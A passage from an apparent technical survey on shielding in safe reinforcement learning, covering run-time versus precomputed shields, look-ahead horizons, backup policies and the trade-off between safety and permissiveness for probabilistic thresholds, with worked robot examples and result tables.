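The simple agent could hardly have learned to avoid the other snake by itself, however, because its only input was the distance to the next apple. The gap between 54 and 96 therefore shows mainly how much a shield helps an agent that cannot see the danger. The 2022 paper repeats the comparison with a neural network that receives the map and the positions of both snakes. Some of the shields in this experiment also gave the learner a penalty of 100 points for each action they blocked, so that it could learn which actions were dangerous without trying them. The reward encouraged the agent to win by cutting off its opponent, a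 risky tactic. The numbers are wins in 1,000 games:

| Shield during training | Wins without a shield afterwards | Wins with a shield afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Blocks risks above 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Blocks risks above 0.01 and gives penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Blocks risks above 0.5 and gives penalties | 741 | 925 |

With this stronger learner, a shield adds only about four percentage points to the win rate of the agent that trained without one. Shielded agents lost only when the opponent ate its apples first. The table also shows that an agent trained with a shield comes to depend on it. When playing without a shield, that agent won 698 games, compared with 870 for the agent trained without one. The penalties closed less than half of this gap.

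A more cautious agent, rewarded for apples but not for cutting off the other snake, earned slightly less reward during training with a limit of 0.01 than with a limit of 0.5. This was because the stricter shield kept it away from apples that involved even a small risk, giving the opponent time to finish first.

### In advance or during the run

Könighofer and colleagues compare their sub-second computations with the roughly six hours it took to compute the Pac-Man shield in advance. The comparison is rough. Pac-Man has four ghosts, but that computation treated each one separately and looked only ten steps ahead. Snake has one opponent, whose long body makes the model larger.

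The six hours cover all decisions, whereas the half second covers only one, so a run-time shield uses up six hours after 43,200 decisions. A learner that trains for longer than that in an unchanging maze would need less computing time with a table made in advance, provided that such a table is feasible. It may not be for a long horizon. Könighofer and colleagues estimate that a table for a horizon near 30 would take days, because there are thousands of decision states and each takes ten seconds or more. A factory robot whose tasks last several minutes could still do each computation before it reaches its next decision.

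Memory use follows the same pattern. An advance shield stores a risk for every action in every state, and Könighofer and colleagues warn of huge tables with slow look-ups. A run-time shield can discard each small MDP once the robot has made its decision. For models of moderate size, though, the table is manageable. In their 2026 experiments, Heck and colleagues computed the minimal risks of all states in under a second, even for a drone model with 87,000 states. A δ-shield for this model added about 14 megabytes to the simulation's memory use and answered roughly 2,200 queries per second. There is little reason to compute at run time for a model of this size with fixed surroundings. Run-time computation becomes worthwhile for larger models, such as the factory with four transporters, whose 1.6 billion arrangements are too many to analyse in full.

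A run-time shield is easier to adapt to change than one computed in advance. If someone closes a corridor, the program can use the new map from the next decision on, while an advance shield may need a complete recomputation. Könighofer and colleagues also recommend the method for environments that are unknown when the designer builds the system. This works for an unknown layout, since the program needs the map only as far as the robot and the transporters can get within the horizon. But if a new kind of vehicle appears and nobody knows how often it turns left, computing the shield at run time does not supply that information any more than computing it in advance would.

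Computing shields at run time has not become the standard, even among the people who proposed it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a library that adds shields to common Python learning programs. The library computes all the risks once, before training, and stores them. It works with an explicit list of states, which limits it to small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer plan to handle larger ones by analysing models in compressed form, which would still be done in advance.

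### Run-time methods since 2025

The phrase "online shielding" now has more than one meaning. Heck and colleagues use it for a shield that starts out strict and becomes more permissive after each episode, as it collects choices it can prove safe. The shield runs alongside the agent and answers more than 700 queries per second, but it needs a model checker to compute the minimal risks for the whole MDP beforehand.

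*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) stays closer to the original idea. At each step, the program collects all the states that the agent's policy could lead to within the next N steps. If any of them lies outside the region where a given backup controller can keep the agent safe, the program simulates the coming steps with the shield switched on and uses the results to choose an action with a high predicted reward. The method ignores how probable each possible outcome is. A larger N takes more computation. The backup controller guarantees safety for any N, so a short look-ahead can only reduce the reward. However, someone has to construct that controller in advance.

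Some systems learn the model beforehand and estimate only the risk at run time. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) monitors agents controlled by large language models in simulated households and in driving. It counts transitions in recorded runs to build a Markov chain, which is an MDP without choices. During a run, it computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. This takes less than 50 milliseconds for the household agents and about 100 milliseconds for driving. In the household tasks, prompting the agent again after a warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent and preserved 80 percent of the completed tasks. Stopping the agent reduced it by 94 percent but preserved fewer completed tasks. A shield uses the minimal risk the agent could achieve, whereas *ProbGuard*'s probability describes what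 this particular agent tends to do, so the model has to be learned again if the agent changes.

Computing the shield at run time is also attractive for agents that cannot observe the state directly. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) points out that the shield then only has to cover the sets of states that the agent's perception predicts in operation. The time per decision depends heavily on the method. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) reports that, on an aircraft-taxiing problem, the simplest shield that keeps track of past observations took 9.4 microseconds and the most elaborate one took 83 milliseconds. The latter was too slow to run on a larger refuelling problem.

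## What a limited look-ahead guarantees beyond its horizon

A shield that looks h steps ahead gives each action a in state s the risk

Σ P(s, a, s′) · Vʰ⁻¹(s′)

This is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps that the agent can achieve if it takes action a now. It excludes violations after step h. As Könighofer and colleagues note for their run-time shield, the agent achieves this probability only if all its later decisions are the safest ones.

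Most shielded agents do not meet this condition. At the next step the shield computes new risks for a window that ends one step later, and the agent may take any action that passes. The h-step risk is also never higher than the risk over unlimited time, because violations after the horizon can only add to the total risk. Blocking an action whose h-step risk exceeds a fixed limit is therefore justified, but an action below the limit may still be too dangerous over unlimited time.

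### Waiting for ever

The robot at the edge of the busy lane can wait, with a collision risk of 0.05 per step, or cross once, with a risk of 0.2. Over a horizon of four steps, waiting has a lower risk (0.185) than crossing, so a shield with δ = 1 allows only waiting. If the robot survives a step, it is in the same state with the same horizon, so the shield again allows only waiting. The probability of a collision rises to 0.64 after 20 steps and 0.994 after 100, and tends to 1, whereas crossing at once would have kept it at 0.2.

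Even with a more lenient δ, a short horizon can make the robot wait forever. With δ = 0.5 and a horizon of four, the shield allows both waiting and crossing. With a horizon of two, the risk of waiting is 0.0975, which is less than half the 0.2 risk of crossing, so the shield always blocks crossing.

The same failure occurs in controllers that try to reach a goal. *LePlanner* (2026) describes it in a controller that plans with a learned model of its environment, and calls it "horizon-reset procrastination". The original objective scored only the distance to the goal at the end of the plan, five planning blocks ahead. Even when the goal was one block away, the predicted distance was smallest at block five. Since the deadline moved back with every new plan, the controller could approach the goal indefinitely without arriving. A new objective that rewarded arriving early and staying there removed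 the effect.

Finishing each plan before making a new one would not help the robot, because the next four-step plan also starts with waiting. A horizon that shrinks with each step helps if the task really ends.

### Traps

A state can be safe for h steps even though every continuation ends in a violation. Suppose a one-way ramp leads down to a closed gate, and a robot that enters the ramp hits the gate eight steps later whatever it does. With a horizon of five, entering the ramp has a risk of 0. If the only alternative has a five-step risk of 0.01, a δ-shield with any positive δ blocks the alternative, forcing the robot onto the ramp. Once the gate is within five steps, every action has a risk of 1, so the shield blocks none of them.

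*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls a state irrecoverable if a violation is unavoidable from it, and assumes that the violation follows within some fixed number of steps, H*. A perfect planner that looks at least H* steps ahead can then avoid irrecoverable states. In a finite model with an acceptable risk of zero, such a number always exists. The safety game removes a state in round k if the environment can force a violation within k steps, so the number of rounds until the game stops is a sufficient horizon. However, finding this number requires analyzing the whole model, which a limited look-ahead is meant to avoid.

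The look-ahead a shield needs differs greatly from task to task. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) added a shield with a five-step look-ahead to trained agents. Without further training, the agents then satisfied all the rules that the paper classes as shallow. One rule for a bowling game would have needed a look-ahead of hundreds of frames, and the amount of computation grew exponentially with the look-ahead.

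Brorholt and colleagues varied the horizon from 6 to 200 steps in five small environments. In one of them, the agent starts by choosing between a safe road and a riskier, more rewarding one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps.

| Horizon | Two roads: unsafe episodes | Two roads: reward | Gravity well: unsafe episodes | Gravity well: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
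| 50 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

On the two roads, the final policy was no safer with a shield whose horizon was up to 75 steps than without one. Near the gravity well, where the agent collects rewards close to a point that may pull it in, each extension of the horizon made the policy somewhat safer but reduced its reward. Part of that reduction may come from the model, since these shields used the worst transition probabilities compatible with the data, and the effect of such pessimism compounds over a long horizon.

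### The same small risk again and again

If a shield guarantees a risk of at most 0.01 for each window of h steps, the probability of a violation over 100 successive windows can reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63.

Even this figure assumes that the agent follows the safest plan to the end of each window. Any fixed cut-off per action lets risk build up faster if the agent chooses a new action at every step. Here it can take an immediate risk of 0.01 each time, so the total can reach 0.63 after 100 steps instead of 100 windows. A longer horizon does not help if these actions carry no risk after the step in which they are taken, because their risk is then 0.01 for every h.

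### A value for the time after the horizon

The usual recursion starts with V⁰ = 0 in every state that is not unsafe, which amounts to assuming that nothing can go wrong after the horizon. This assumption causes both delay and traps. The remedy is to start from an upper bound on the remaining risk.

The simplest upper bound uses a terminal safe set C, which contains no unsafe state and in which every state has an action whose possible outcomes are all in C. The recursion starts with 0 in C and 1 everywhere else, so a run counts as a failure unless it is in C when the look-ahead ends. If C is the parking bay, the robot at the lane needs only one step of look-ahead to distinguish crossing from waiting. Crossing has a risk of 0.2, while waiting has a risk of 1 because it leaves the robot outside C. The ramp also gets a risk of 1, because no run from there reaches C.

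More generally, the recursion can start from any inductive function β, a bound that one round of the recursion does not increase in any state. The terminal safe set is the special case where β takes only the values 0 and 1. The table shows the one-step risks for different starting values.

| Value at the horizon | Risk of waiting | Risk of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 unless a collision has happened | 0.05 | 0.2 |
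| 0 in the bay, 1 elsewhere | 1 | 0.2 |
| Inductive bound with β(A) = 0.3 | 0.335 | 0.2 |
| Exact minimal risk, 0.2 in A | 0.24 | 0.2 |

This also solves the problem of replanning. Let g be the result of applying h − 1 rounds of the recursion to β. If one round does not increase β, the next round does not increase the result either, so g is inductive too. At each step the agent takes the action with the smallest average value of g over the next states, and this average is at most g(s). The proof for inductive functions covers every policy with that property, so the total risk from s over unlimited time is at most g(s), however often the agent replans.

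A shield can keep risk from accumulating in the same way, by allowing only actions for which the average of g over the next states is at most g(s). Every policy run under the shield then has a total risk of at most g(s₀). This restricts the agent's choice of actions, and if g equals the minimal risk, the shield allows only the safest ones.

If the shield uses an upper bound on risk at the horizon, a look-ahead that is too short makes it overly cautious. For example, a robot in an empty corridor, 20 steps from the nearest bay, has a computed risk of 1 if the horizon is 10 steps and C contains only the bays. Extending the horizon can lower the computed risk but never raise it, so a longer look-ahead gives the agent more freedom.

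*Robust MITL planning under uncertain navigation times* (2024) applies a similar idea to rules with time limits. The planner optimizes over a short horizon and assumes the worst case beyond it. This gives a lower bound on the timing margin with which the robot meets the rule, and the paper shows that the bound holds no matter how many times the planner replans.

A learned value at the horizon does not give the same proof. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) uses safety critics, which are learned estimates of future violations, to extend the look-ahead without the computation needed to simulate more steps. However, a critic can underestimate the risk, and its values may not be inductive.

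### Keeping a backup policy available

Finding an inductive function may be hard, but a designer often knows a simple way to make a robot safe, such as braking. Model predictive shielding uses this as a backup policy and hands control to it when necessary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proves that the method keeps a system safe indefinitely.

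The method needs a backup policy and a set C of safe states that this policy never leaves once inside. A state is recoverable if the backup policy, starting there, reaches C within N steps without entering an unsafe state. Before each action, the shield checks whether the next state would be recoverable. If so, it allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the backup policy's action. For a running robot, C could be the states in which it stands upright, and the backup policy would bring it to a halt. The robot does not have to stop completely each time the backup policy takes over, because the learned policy regains control as soon as its action passes the check.

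Bastani assumes that each action has only one outcome, but the proof also works for random outcomes if a state is "recoverable" when every possible run of the backup policy from it reaches C safely within N steps. The system starts in C, where every state is recoverable. Suppose the current state is recoverable.

- If the shield lets the learned policy's action through, every possible next state is recoverable, because the shield has just checked this.
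- If the shield uses the backup policy and the current state is in C, the next state is in C too.
- If the shield uses the backup policy outside C, every possible run from the current state reaches C within N steps. After one of these steps, at most N − 1 remain, so the next state is again recoverable.

By induction, every state in the run is recoverable. No recoverable state is unsafe, so the shielded agent never breaks the rule, even though each check covers only N steps.

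The check follows one policy instead of comparing all action sequences, so its running time grows only linearly with N when each action has one outcome. Bastani also notes that the shield can stop a check that takes too long and treat the state as unrecoverable. This may restrict the agent more than necessary, but it doesn't make the agent less safe. A robot with Könighofer and colleagues' run-time shield, by contrast, may have to wait for the result.

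Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that has to move to the right while balancing a pole. The learned policy, trained on runs of 200 steps, was almost never safe on runs of 1,000 steps without a shield, but always safe with one. A version without a recovery policy was also safe but hardly moved, because it could not leave the states around the upright position.

### What survives when outcomes are random

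Sometimes no backup policy is guaranteed to succeed, and the designer has to accept one that succeeds with, for example, probability 0.99. The induction then fails in its last case. The backup policy's next step may lead with probability 0.98 to a state from which it always succeeds, and with probability 0.02 to a state from which it succeeds with probability 0.5. The average success probability is still 0.99, but the condition no longer holds in the second state.

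Beyond the horizon, the guarantee holds only on average. The backup policy's probability of failure is an inductive function, so it can serve as the value at the horizon. The last row of the table above shows the result when the backup policy is "cross at once".

Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, estimate recoverability by simulation. They run the backup controller many times with random disturbances and fit a box around the simulated states at each step. A state counts as recoverable if all the boxes lie in the safe region and the last one lies in C. They prove that if the current state is recoverable with high probability, so is the next one, with the probability averaged over the next disturbance. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee safety forever, and that their assumptions allow no stronger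 guarantee, because a large disturbance may push the system out of the safe region at any step.

In the experiments, the shielded system was safe in every run, although the probability of reaching the goal fell by about 20 percent in the hardest task. These runs did not satisfy the theorem's conditions. For a system with four state variables, an error of 0.01 per box and 99 percent confidence, the formula requires about 600,000 simulated runs per check. The experiments used 1,500, and the boxes were computed only once, from a fixed starting state.

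Over a finite number of steps, the failure probabilities can be added up. Suppose that whenever the shield lets an action through at step t, the backup policy would fail afterwards with probability at most εₜ. Any violation happens while the backup policy is in control, after some last action that the shield let through. The probability of a violation is therefore at most the sum of all εₜ. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) prove such a bound in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*. Keeping the total at 0.01 over 1,000 steps allows an average tolerance of only 0.00001 per step.

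For the bound to hold over unlimited time, the tolerances must shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest ε/((t + 1)²π²). With ε = 0.01, the tolerance after 1,000 steps is about one in a billion, so the shield keeps getting stricter and may eventually leave every action to the backup policy. The bound also requires a set C that the backup policy never leaves under any disturbance. Goodall and Belardinelli obtain this set by assuming that disturbances are bounded.

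A weak backup policy can make the guarantee nearly worthless in practice. In one simulation, a one-legged robot that was supposed to hop forward never fell and collected the full reward for staying upright, but the shield overrode the learned policy at every step.

### The case for a short horizon

All these remedies need a state in which the agent can stay safe forever, or at least a useful bound on the total risk, and often neither exists. If every policy eventually causes a violation with probability 1, no terminal safe set exists and the only inductive function is 1 everywhere. A shield can then distinguish a reckless action from a careful one only over a limited horizon.

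Modelling errors are another reason to keep the horizon short. Suppose that for every action, the model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most η. The computed risk of a policy over h steps is then off by at most h · η. With η = 0.005, the error is at most 0.05 over ten steps. Over 200 steps, the error bound reaches 1, so the computed risk guarantees nothing. Using an upper bound on the risk from the states at the horizon does not avoid this problem, because that bound also comes from a model.

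If a task has a known end, the designer can compromise by letting the bound depend on k, the number of steps left. With the one-in-a-billion sensor fault, the bay's remaining risk is at most k billionths, which is a useful value at the horizon even though the bay is not safe forever.

### Choosing h

In their survey, Könighofer and colleagues warn that the time span an enforcer has to plan for may not be known. For a robot among fixed obstacles, it can be derived from the braking time. A robot that drives at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 seconds and 2 metres to stop. If it is 1.5 metres from a wall, it hits the wall after one second even with full braking. With steps of a tenth of a second, a look-ahead of five steps gives this state a risk of zero, while 20 steps are enough to detect every such collision. The designer has to add the robot's reaction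 time to the braking time. The robot must also be safe once it has stopped, which it is not in a lane where transporters pass.

If the task has a fixed length, the horizon never needs to exceed the number of steps left. In Brorholt and colleagues' aircraft environment, where every episode ends after 20 steps, the results were identical for all horizons from 25 to 200.

Results that stop changing as h increases do not reliably show that h is large enough. On the two roads, the results did not change between 6 and 75 steps, and the danger appeared only at 100.

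A short look-ahead with a backup policy or another upper bound at its end is the better choice when braking time and task length are unknown or too long to compute. Goodall and Belardinelli note that their safety proof does not depend on the number of recovery steps N. A small N saves computation but makes the shield more restrictive, and increasing N beyond some point makes little difference.

A designer who has an upper bound can also run the recursion from that bound as well as from the lower one, as in interval iteration. An action meets the limit if both results are below it and exceeds the limit if both are above it. If the limit lies between the two results, the program can look further ahead while there is time, and otherwise block the action.

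## Why a probability threshold forces a choice between safety and permissiveness

An ideal shield would keep every agent within the safety threshold and never interfere with an agent that already meets it. Absolute shields do both when the threshold is zero. Heck and colleagues proved in May 2026 that no method can produce such a shield for every MDP when the threshold is strictly between 0 and 1. This is true even if the designer knows the exact risk of every action over unlimited time, and however much memory and computing time the method uses. They also worked out what a shield can still guarantee.

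### What the shield receives

A shield in their framework bases its output on the history and the agent's proposed choice. The history contains the states visited, the actions taken, and the distribution from which the agent drew each action.

The distributions matter because an agent can take a risk that its actions don't reveal. The earlier robot, which has to pass two crossings and a gate, takes no extra risk at the first crossing if it always waits there. If it tosses a coin to decide between waiting and hurrying, it takes some extra risk even when the coin comes up "wait".

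A shield turns every policy into another policy. At each step it receives the choices carried out so far, including its own corrections, together with the agent's new proposal. The shield allows a policy if it leaves all the policy's choices unchanged. Heck and colleagues define two guarantees:

- *Strong safety*: whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded policy reaches an unsafe state with probability at most ν.
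- *Strong permissiveness*: the shield allows every policy that reaches an unsafe state with probability at most ν.

Strong safety and strong permissiveness are each easy to achieve alone. A shield that permits only the safest actions is strongly safe if some policy meets the threshold, and a shield that never intervenes is strongly permissive.

### Two aisles

A small example is enough to prove the impossibility. A sorting gate sends the robot into the left or right aisle, each with probability 0.5. In either aisle the robot can stop, which is harmless, or drive on, which always ends in a collision. The safety threshold is 0.5.

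| In the left aisle | In the right aisle | Total risk | Within the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 0 | Yes |
| Drive on | Stop | 0.5 | Yes |
| Stop | Drive on | 0.5 | Yes |
| Drive on | Drive on | 1 | No |

Suppose a shield is both strongly safe and strongly permissive, and the agent's policy is to drive on in both aisles. To be strongly safe, the shield must change the policy's choice in at least one aisle. Suppose it does so in the left aisle. A second policy, which drives on in the left aisle but stops in the right, has a risk of 0.5, so a strongly permissive shield must leave it unchanged. But in the left aisle, both policies give the shield the same history and the same proposal, so the shield returns the same output for both and changes the second policy too, even though that policy is safe. If the shield intervenes in the right aisle instead, the same argument applies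 with the aisles swapped.

More memory would not help, because whether driving on in the left aisle is acceptable depends on what the robot would have done in the right aisle, and the run contains no evidence of that. In the four-step example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, all the risky choices lie on one path, so a shield with memory can let a non-randomizing agent take one risk and block the next.

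The argument extends to any threshold ν strictly between 0 and 1. Let x be the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2. The probability of reaching each aisle is now x, the probability of going directly to a collision is ν − x, and the remaining outcome is safe. Driving on in only one aisle brings the total risk to exactly ν, and driving on in both brings it to ν + x. For a threshold of 0.1, the totals are 0.1 and 0.15.

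The result depends on what the agent has to disclose. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025), the agent must also declare how much risk it will take in each possible next state, so a shield can enforce the threshold and still leave the best safe policy available.

### Assuming the best or the worst

A shield without such declarations must make an assumption about the branches that the run did not take. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the safest possible behaviour on those branches, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes the most dangerous.

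The optimistic shield adds up the *incurred risk*, which measures how much riskier the agent's choices on the current path have been than the safest ones:

incurred risk = Σ pₖ · (qₖ − V_min(sₖ))

The sum runs over all steps up to and including the proposed choice. At step k, pₖ is the probability of reaching state sₖ along this path, given the choices made, and qₖ is the risk of the choice made in sₖ if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield accepts the proposal if the incurred risk is at most ν − V_min(s₀). This condition is natural because V_min(s₀) plus the incurred risk is the total risk of a policy that makes these choices on this path and the safest ones everywhere else.

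The pessimistic shield starts from the maximal risk and adds up the *incurred safety*:

incurred safety = Σ pₖ · (V_max(sₖ) − Qₖ)

Here Qₖ is the risk of the choice if the agent acts as dangerously as possible afterwards. The shield accepts the proposal if the incurred safety is at least V_max(s₀) − ν. If a proposal fails, both shields restrict it to the safest actions and rescale their probabilities. Both can keep a running total instead of going through the whole history at every step.

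Hurrying at either of the two crossings causes a collision with probability 0.1, as does the gate. The minimal risk at the start is 0.1, the maximal risk is 0.271, and the threshold is 0.2. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between waiting and hurrying at the first crossing.

- If it acts as safely as possible afterwards, hurrying has a risk of 0.19 and waiting a risk of 0.1, for an average of 0.145. The incurred risk is 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045. The limit is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the optimistic shield allows the coin toss.
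- If it acts as dangerously as possible afterwards, the risks are 0.271 and 0.19, for an average of 0.2305. The incurred safety is 0.271 − 0.2305 = 0.0405. The shield requires at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071, so the pessimistic shield blocks the coin toss and the robot waits.

Applying the same formulas at the second crossing shows how the two shields treat a robot that does not randomize:

| Plan at the two crossings | Total risk | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
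|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, wait | 0.1 | No change | No change |
| Hurry, wait | 0.19 | No change | Changed to wait, wait |
| Wait, hurry | 0.19 | No change | No change |
| Hurry, hurry | 0.271 | Changed to hurry, wait | Changed to wait, hurry |

The optimistic shield makes exactly the right decisions here, which no δ-shield could do. The pessimistic shield lets the robot hurry only after waiting, because waiting gives an incurred safety of 0.081, more than the required 0.071. The pessimistic shield therefore changes a plan that was already safe.

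The optimistic shield fails if the robot randomizes. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to wait or hurry at the first crossing, and always hurries at the second. If it waited at the first, hurrying at the second raises the incurred risk to 0.045 + 0.5 · 0.09 = 0.09. If it hurried at the first and got through, the incurred risk rises to 0.045 + 0.45 · 0.09 = 0.0855. Both are below 0.1, so the shield does not intervene, but the total risk is 0.2305. The shield allows this because it counts the later risk for only one outcome of the coin toss at a time.

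### Innocent or guilty until proven otherwise

Each of these shields has one strong guarantee and a weak version of the other.

- *Weak safety*: at every point of every run, some safe policy would have made the same choices up to then as the shielded agent.
- *Weak permissiveness*: the shield changes a proposal only if some unsafe policy would have made the same choices so far, including the proposal.

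The optimistic shield is strongly permissive and weakly safe. It never interferes with a safe policy, because the policy's behaviour on other branches is at least as risky as the shield assumes, so the shield's estimate is within the threshold whenever the true risk is. The pessimistic shield is strongly safe and weakly permissive. It permits only the safest actions until the choices on a path have accumulated enough incurred safety that even the most dangerous behaviour elsewhere cannot push the total risk above the threshold. Heck and colleagues liken the optimistic shield to treating a policy as innocent until proven guilty, and the pessimistic shield to treating it as guilty until proven innocent. The δ-shield is neither weakly safe nor weakly permissive.

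Weak safety does little to limit the total risk. In the example with two aisles, the optimistic shield lets the robot drive on in either one, because the incurred risk in each aisle is 0.5 · 1 = 0.5. A robot that drives on whichever aisle it enters is therefore certain to collide, even though the threshold is 0.5. If the gate instead led to 100 aisles with equal probability, the shield would allow driving on in all of them even at a threshold of 0.01. The pessimistic shield forbids driving on with any positive probability in either of the two aisles, so the robot cannot use any of the risk the designer was willing to accept.

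"Optimistic" has another meaning in work on learned models. Brorholt and colleagues call a shield optimistic if it uses the most favourable transition probabilities compatible with the data, regardless of how the agent behaves on other branches.

### Saturated shields

The pessimistic shield is needlessly strict in the two aisles. Another shield could let the robot drive on in the left aisle and always make it stop in the right one. The total risk would be at most 0.5 whatever the agent did, so this shield is strongly safe. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated because it cannot allow any further policy without losing that guarantee.

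Another saturated shield allows the risk only in the right aisle, and infinitely many others split it between the two aisles. For any p from 0 to 1, a shield can let the robot drive on with probability at most p in the left aisle and at most 1 − p in the right, so the total risk is at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. None of these shields is more permissive than another, since each allows some policies that the others block.

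Neither the threshold nor the safety rule determines p, so the designer has to decide where the agent may take risks. If the left aisle contains nothing of value and the right aisle contains a shortcut worth the risk, a shield with p = 1 is as permissive as a safe shield can be, but it gives the agent nothing useful.

The optimistic shield allows a choice after a given history exactly when at least one saturated shield does. The pessimistic shield allows only choices that every saturated shield allows, and Heck and colleagues conjecture that it allows all such choices.

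A saturated shield exists whenever some policy meets the threshold, but the general proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no way to compute the shield. If the model has no cycles, a designer can treat every path as a separate state and solve a linear program, but there are usually too many paths for this to be practical.

### Building a safe shield from recorded runs

Heck and colleagues approach saturation step by step, using a log in which each entry pairs a history with the choice an agent proposed after it. The construction starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions and goes through the log in order. It adds each entry to the permitted choices, along with the earlier choices needed to reach that history, only if the enlarged shield is still strongly safe.

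To check this, the program computes the risk of the worst policy that the enlarged shield would allow:

V(h) = the larger of V_min(s) and the highest risk of any listed choice after h

where s is the last state of the history h. The risk of a listed choice is the average of V over the histories that can follow it. Since the list is finite, every history eventually leaves it, and from there on the shield permits only the safest actions, so V equals the minimal risk. The new entry stays if V at the start is at most ν.

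Suppose the first entry in the log from the two aisles is driving on in the left aisle. Adding it gives a worst case of 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5, so the program keeps it. The next entry, driving on in the right aisle, would raise the worst case to 1, so the program rejects it. If the entries came in the opposite order, the program would keep the right-aisle entry and reject the left-aisle one.

An unimportant choice early in the log can use up risk that the agent later needs for a more valuable one. Heck and colleagues suggest running the first entries through another shield to filter out the less useful ones. They also prove that every decision about a logged entry matches that of some saturated shield. The constructed shield is therefore never stricter on the logged choices than safety requires, given the entries it has already accepted. It remains strict after histories outside the log.

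If a saturated shield allows two distributions over actions after the same history, it also allows every mixture of them. For example, if a robot may hurry with probability 0.2 or 0.6, it may also hurry with probability 0.4. The program can therefore permit mixtures of listed choices without further checks.

### Updating between runs but not during them

In the online version, the shield starts with an empty list, and the program extends it after each episode using the choices the agent proposed, so the designer doesn't need a log in advance.

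When a robot always tries to hurry, the shield makes it wait at both crossings in the first episode. The program then adds two entries to the list, "hurry at the first crossing" and "hurry at the second after waiting at the first". Each leads to a total risk of 0.19, and no allowed policy has a higher risk. In the second episode, the shield lets the robot hurry at the first crossing but not at the second, because hurrying twice is not on the list. Afterwards the program tests that entry, calculates a risk of 0.271 and rejects it. From then on, the robot can hurry once per episode, at either crossing.

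The agent has to wait until the next episode to use a choice that the program could have approved at once. Updating the shield immediately would remove this delay but break the guarantee. Suppose the robot in the two-aisle example plans to drive on in both aisles. If the gate sends it left, the program tests "drive on in the left aisle", finds a worst case of 0.5, and permits it immediately. If the gate sends it right, the list is still empty, so the program permits "drive on in the right aisle" for the same reason. Either shield is safe if it is in place before the gate opens. Here, however, the shield depends on which way the gate sends the robot, so the robot collides with probability 1.

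If the designer updates the shield only between episodes, it is fixed before any chance event in an episode, so the threshold holds for each episode but not for the whole training period. With a threshold of 0.05, the expected number of violations over 100 episodes can be as high as five.

### One list per state

A shield that distinguishes every history learns slowly, because what it permits after one history doesn't determine what it permits after another that ends in the same state. A memoryless shield permits the same choices in a state no matter how the agent got there. Each accepted entry therefore applies to every history that ends in that state, and the shield takes up less memory. However, it cannot account for risks the agent has already taken. At the crossings, a safe memoryless shield can allow hurrying at only one crossing, whereas a shield with memory can let the robot choose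 where to hurry.

Researchers knew of this problem before they used the term "shield" in reinforcement learning. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) describes a model with a risk threshold of 0.3 and two decisions: a or b in one state, and c or d in another. Only the policy that chooses a and c exceeds the threshold, with a risk of 0.36. The other three policies are safe, and together they use all four actions. If a list of permitted actions for each state allows all three safe policies, it therefore also allows a with c.

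Junges and colleagues prove that the number of forbidden combinations can grow exponentially with the number of states, so instead of listing them all, their method computes one safe set of permitted actions at a time. A learner finds the lowest-cost policy within that set. The method then excludes this policy and looks for another set, repeating until the cost is low enough or provably the lowest possible.

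*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) measures permissiveness by assigning a penalty to each blocked action and looking for safe lists with a low total penalty. It proves that lists drawn at random can be more permissive than fixed ones. In the two-aisle example with a threshold of 0.25, a fixed list must forbid driving on in both aisles. A random list can permit it in the left aisle half of the time, which gives a total risk of at most 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25. Finding the lists with the lowest total penalty is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Heck and colleagues avoid this search by starting from the choices an agent actually makes.

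Their memoryless shields are still strongly safe, because the program checks the worst case before adding an entry. Other memoryless shields lack this check. For example, Brorholt and colleagues' August 2026 shield has no memory, to reduce computation, and doesn't account for the risk taken before the current state.

### Four models and three agents

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models:

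- a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, with 15 states,
- the power-management problem, with 797 states,
- two drone-delivery tasks with obstacles and a zone where the drone can crash into other drones, with 1,859 and about 87,000 states.

They used three agents per model: a greedy one that maximized reward and ignored safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that picked actions uniformly at random. The thresholds were 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for the corridor and 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 for the other models. They built the offline shields from a log of one million steps by the same agent that they then tested.

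Each entry in the table gives the probability of a violation, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed over the first 50 steps:

| Model, agent, threshold | No shield | Absolute | Additive | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 / 77% | 0.479 / 100% | 0.047 / 84% | 0.050 / 85% | 0.044 / 84% |
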